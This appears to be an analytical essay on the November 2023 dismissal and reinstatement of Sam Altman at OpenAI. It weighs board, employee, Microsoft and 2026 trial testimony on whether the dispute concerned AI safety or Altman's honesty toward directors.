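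Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff weakened the directors more than anything else that weekend. Toner testified that it "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threats to leave, and that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. On Friday, Toner could argue that the mission might survive the company's destruction, so the directors' duty to the mission could justify a confrontation. By Monday, if OpenAI collapsed, most of its researchers would probably continue the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss anyone, so that duty now gave the directors a reason to settle.

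Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said that hiring the staff was not his preferred outcome, but that losing them to competitors would have been the worst. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. His stated preference is plausible, since Microsoft had already committed its money to OpenAI as it was. But he didn't need to demand Altman's return once the staff had somewhere to go.

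### Monday: the letter

At 4:30 a.m. on 20 November an employee phoned D'Angelo and told him the company would collapse unless he resigned within 30 minutes. D'Angelo hung up. That morning more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned.

Murati's name came first on the letter, whose signatories complained that the directors had replaced her as interim chief executive "against the best interests of the company". By the Times's account, however, she had told the directors on Saturday that she could not go on. She testified that she wanted Altman back because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and she was concerned about it "completely blowing up", The Standard reported.

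Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that Murati failed to see that her own support would have done so. Murati was watching for the direction of the wind, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The criticism is partly fair, because Murati, as interim chief executive, was well placed to tell the staff about her own troubles with Altman, which had helped to persuade the directors to dismiss him. But the directors had given her less than a day's notice, and it's doubtful that she could have held the company together after Brockman and the head of research had left.

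Sutskever signed the petition too, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The night before, Brockman's wife, Anna, had approached him in tears in the office lobby and urged him to reconsider, but he had stood stone-faced. He testified in 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati texted Scott, "Ilya signed our petition," as evidence that the board was close to resigning. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so the three independent directors still had a majority without Sutskever, but they had lost the only director whom the researchers regarded as one of their own.

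### The share sale

The employees also had money at stake, which the Times article does not mention. Before the dismissal, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was arranging to lead a purchase of up to $1 billion of OpenAI shares, and possibly more, from employees and other investors. The price valued the company at $86 billion, according to The Information. If only the 770 employees sold, $1 billion split evenly would be about $1.3 million each.

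By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell shares told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. By that night the sale looked likely again, because staff were working to bring Altman back. Employees had a strong financial reason to want the dismissal reversed, but nobody has established how many signed the letter for that reason. Within hours of the announcement, the executives had threatened to leave, and the directors' refusal to explain themselves was reason enough for anger. And if staff trusted Microsoft to match their shares, they could protect much of their money by leaving, even if Altman did not return. Gulf News reported in February 2024 that the dismissal had delayed the sale but did not stop it.

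### Tuesday: the settlement

D'Angelo and Altman broke the deadlock on 21 November by talking to each other. D'Angelo suggested Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, as a director, and Altman liked the idea. With Summers on the board, Altman gave up his demand for a seat and accepted an independent investigation of his leadership and dismissal.

By late that evening they had a deal. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. D'Angelo would stay on the board, joined by Taylor and Summers, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave. Microsoft would eventually join as a nonvoting observer. The old directors had failed to keep Altman out of the company, but they had secured the investigation and kept him off the board.

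Altman had checked the names with Microsoft during the day. Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, whom Altman's own side had suggested to the directors on Sunday. According to GeekWire, Nadella acknowledged in court that he objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft did not get its way on Summers, whom Smith thought "too risky a proposition". Altman replied that he would accept him anyway: "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

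Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. Both statements are true, but the directors were negotiating with Altman, who could take most of their staff to Microsoft and was asking Microsoft which directors it would accept.

Fortune (2023) reported on 22 November that the three directors would choose a larger board, on which both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats. Altman regained his seat in 2024. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested in the texts, joined in March of that year.

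## Whether the dispute was about AI safety or about honesty

Mickle and colleagues presented Altman's dismissal as the climax of a conflict between people who feared AI and people who hoped to profit from it. Most of the incidents they reported fit that conflict poorly, because they concern candour and control of the board, and directors could have the same complaints about the head of any company.

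The reporters had some basis for their view. Mickle and colleagues wrote that the three independent directors were "united by a concern that AI could become more intelligent than humans". But McCauley had sat on the board since 2018 and Toner since 2021, so their worry about AI cannot by itself explain why they dismissed Altman in November 2023. If safety was the cause, the directors should have objected to something OpenAI built or released, or to the speed of its work, and if honesty was the cause, to what Altman told them. Several incidents that came to light later are hard to classify because they concern what Altman told people about safety reviews.

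### The safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to evaluate new models and risky changes to existing ones before users got access to them. The directors of OpenAI's separate nonprofit board seem to have relied largely on Altman to tell them what the reviewers had decided.

The reviews were fairly rough. According to live coverage by Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the reviewers' methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The reviews therefore couldn't guarantee that an approved model was safe, and a model that missed review wasn't necessarily dangerous.

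In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing to release. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from Hagey's book excerpt, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. If it is accurate, Altman gave the directors false information about a safety review, though he may have believed it at the time. It would not mean that the other two enhancements reached users without approval.

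Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India, through Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. Hagey reports that Altman failed to tell the directors. This test did bypass the safety procedure, but Microsoft ran it, and accounts differ on Altman's role. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" it, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* faults him only for not telling the directors.

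People who care about AI safety disagree about how much the Indian test mattered. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified at the 2026 trial that the model was not a huge risk, but she thought the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Mowshowitz considers the test a serious lapse. He connects it with Sydney, the erratic persona of Bing's chatbot, and argues that records of Sydney's behaviour entered the training data of later models and may have affected them permanently. His argument is speculative, and most of those records probably come from Bing's wider launch in 2023, so the missed review in India can explain little of any such effect.

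In the best-documented incident, which Sutskever's memo described, Altman allegedly misreported a legal opinion about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she answered "No", techyes (2026) reported. She had checked with Jason Kwon, a lawyer who joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Altman replied in general terms at the trial. He disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Ortutay and O'Brien reported.

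Mowshowitz thinks the decision to skip the review was "not crazy", but that lying about the lawyers' opinion was unacceptable. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side hired as an expert on nonprofits, took a similar view. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. According to The Mendocino Voice, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safe AI was central to OpenAI's mission. Schizer was paid $1,500 an hour and had not investigated the facts he was asked to assume, but his point is a good one, because a safety review achieves little if an executive can exempt a model from it by misquoting a lawyer.

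Murati, who caught the misstatement, seems to have drawn a narrower conclusion. She described her criticism of Altman as a matter of management, saying she had wanted him to "lead with clarity" and not undermine her ability to do her job. She did not describe the misstatement as a danger to the public.

### ChatGPT and the startup fund

Zilis, who was also a director at the time, gave some support to Toner's complaint that she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about its release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. Both women must have meant the directors who did not work at OpenAI, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board and were running the company.

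On the record, the directors complained that nobody had told them about ChatGPT's release, whereas the complaint in the Times article was about the effect of ChatGPT's success on safety. Toner testified that the directors were worried more about Altman's leadership and his relationships with investors than about ChatGPT's safety, according to a Business Insider report reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. The Times's two sources may still have been right. A director could think that the chatbot itself was harmless but that its success was pushing other companies to cut corners, which is roughly what Toner and her co-authors had written in their paper.

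The OpenAI Startup Fund has even less to do with safety. It held $175 million, and because Altman personally owned it, OpenAI's investors had no share in its profits. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he said he did not benefit from it. Mowshowitz adds that Altman gave tax as a reason for the arrangement. Even if all of that is true, the directors had reason to be annoyed, because they were responsible for policing his conflicts of interest and couldn't do so without knowing what he owned.

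Some of these incidents were about a year old when the directors voted. Toner explained the delay in a May 2024 podcast interview, reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", and that after years of this all four directors concluded they could not believe what he told them. This is plausible, but it makes the case against Altman harder to judge, because a frequent liar and a careless manager whose directors have stopped trusting him will both leave behind many small incidents with innocent explanations.

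### What the directors denied and the lawyers found

Within hours of becoming interim chief executive, Emmett Shear wrote on X that he had checked the directors' reasons for removing Sam Altman before accepting the job, and that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" (Shear, 2023). He added that he would not have taken the job without the directors' support for commercialising OpenAI's models. But Bloomberg, citing an unnamed source, had reported that the directors and Altman disagreed about safety, commercialisation and the speed of development. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* reported both accounts.

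The word "specific" matters in Shear's denial, because directors who had lost confidence in how Altman handled safety in general could truthfully say that they had no specific disagreement with him about it. Shear also had a staff revolt to calm, but he favoured slower AI development himself, so he had no obvious wish to hide a safety motive if he had found one. According to Bajekal and Perrigo's TIME profile of Altman, the board also denied any dispute over the safety of OpenAI's products, the commercialisation of its technology or the pace of its research. The Times article mentions neither denial, although Shear's had been public for nearly three weeks.

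WilmerHale, a law firm hired by a special committee of OpenAI's new board, reached the same conclusion in March 2024. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI published, the lawyers attributed the dismissal to "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman. They found that the directors had not acted out of concern for the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.

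The lawyers criticised the old board for dismissing Altman quickly, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer. They found that the board had believed his dismissal would ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They also found that the board's public statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, accurately recounted its decision and reasons. They concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

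The word "mandate" makes this finding weaker support for Altman than it first appears, because a board may have good reason to dismiss a chief executive even when it isn't obliged to. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the review also found that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

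OpenAI did not publish the full report, which is a serious weakness. The summary does not mention the three enhancements, the test in India or the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, so a reader cannot tell whether the lawyers examined these incidents or whose version they believed. The committee that released it had just recommended that the board endorse Altman's return. In the same announcement, OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. These changes may mean that the new directors found some merit in the complaints about the startup fund and retaliation, but many companies adopt such measures after a public crisis.

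Even so, the finding that product safety was not the cause is probably right, because Toner says the same. She has openly attacked Altman's honesty since the review ended, and if she had dismissed him over a dangerous product, she would have good reason to say so.

### Whether distrust was itself a safety problem

Mowshowitz goes further than WilmerHale, arguing that the board fired Altman for ordinary executive misconduct, chiefly lying to directors about one another and mistreating his staff. He calls the story about AI safety and effective altruism a "false narrative", spread largely by Altman's allies and by people hostile to anyone who worries about AI. He thinks safety mattered only indirectly, because Altman feared safety-minded directors and so tried to remove one.

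The public denials support much of this, but Mowshowitz overstates it in two ways. The Times attributed the directors' worry about ChatGPT to people familiar with their thinking, who are not obviously allies of Altman. He also writes that the directors either had a duty to dismiss Altman or are "outright lying" about what happened. They could also have been sincere but partly wrong, a real possibility given how little of the memo Sutskever had checked. Mowshowitz has a stake in the question too, because he wants AI companies to do more to prevent a loss of control over AI, and the story he rejects made people with that aim look reckless.

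Toner and McCauley connect the two explanations. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors' doubts about their oversight grew as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". On this view, Altman's honesty mattered more than it would at an ordinary company, because the directors were responsible for stopping the business if it endangered people, and they could not do so if they could not trust what he told them about safety reviews.

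This reading explains how the directors could deny any dispute over safety and still complain about the Deployment Safety Board, but it would make almost any lie by the head of an AI company a safety problem. The startup fund and the alleged remark about McCauley would have damaged a board's trust at any company. Toner and McCauley moved closer to the Times's position after they left. In a 2024 article for The Economist, which Hetzner quotes, they wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They drew this lesson from the whole experience, including their defeat, so it may not be why they voted as they did.

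Karen Hao's reporting on Sutskever is the best support for the Times. Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees for a book. The Atlantic published an adapted extract in May 2025, and Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes it at length. By 2023 Sutskever was spending half his time on AI safety and talking about a bunker to protect OpenAI's scientists before the company released artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people. He told the three independent directors that Altman was not the right person to have "the finger on the button for AGI".

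Hao's sources said Sutskever thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and making sound decisions about safety less likely. The complaint about slow research fits poorly with the Times's account. If the dispute had simply been between caution and commerce, a scientist who feared AI should have wanted research to go more slowly. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to reach AGI and did not trust Altman to lead it there. Fear of AI seems to have made Altman's alleged dishonesty intolerable to him, at least, but it was the dishonesty that he documented for the directors.

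### Evidence from after the dismissal

OpenAI later closed the teams that worked on the long-term dangers of AI. In May 2024, after key members left, it disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Campbell testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that her own team, AGI Readiness, would also close. She left because she saw no other role at OpenAI where she could do the work she wanted.

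These closures are weak evidence that the directors acted over safety. The directors could not have known about them in November 2023, and the failed dismissal may have helped cause them, since it removed three directors who worried about AI's dangers and left Altman in a stronger position. Campbell said she was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". The closures may suggest that a worry about Altman's priorities would have been justified, but they don't show that this worry led the directors to vote as they did.

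Campbell is a complicated witness for Musk's side. She supported Altman's return in 2023 because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise collapse and be absorbed by Microsoft, and she conceded that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety.

The trial left the question open. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity, and that his lawyers used the dismissal mainly to attack Altman's credibility. According to Wang, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The lawyers therefore had good reason to focus on lies and little room to explore fears about AI, so the testimony may make honesty seem somewhat more central to the dispute than it was. However, Toner had given honesty as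 the explanation well before the trial.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued after the legal deadline, known as the statute of limitations. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The jury could reach that finding without deciding whether Altman had lied to his board.
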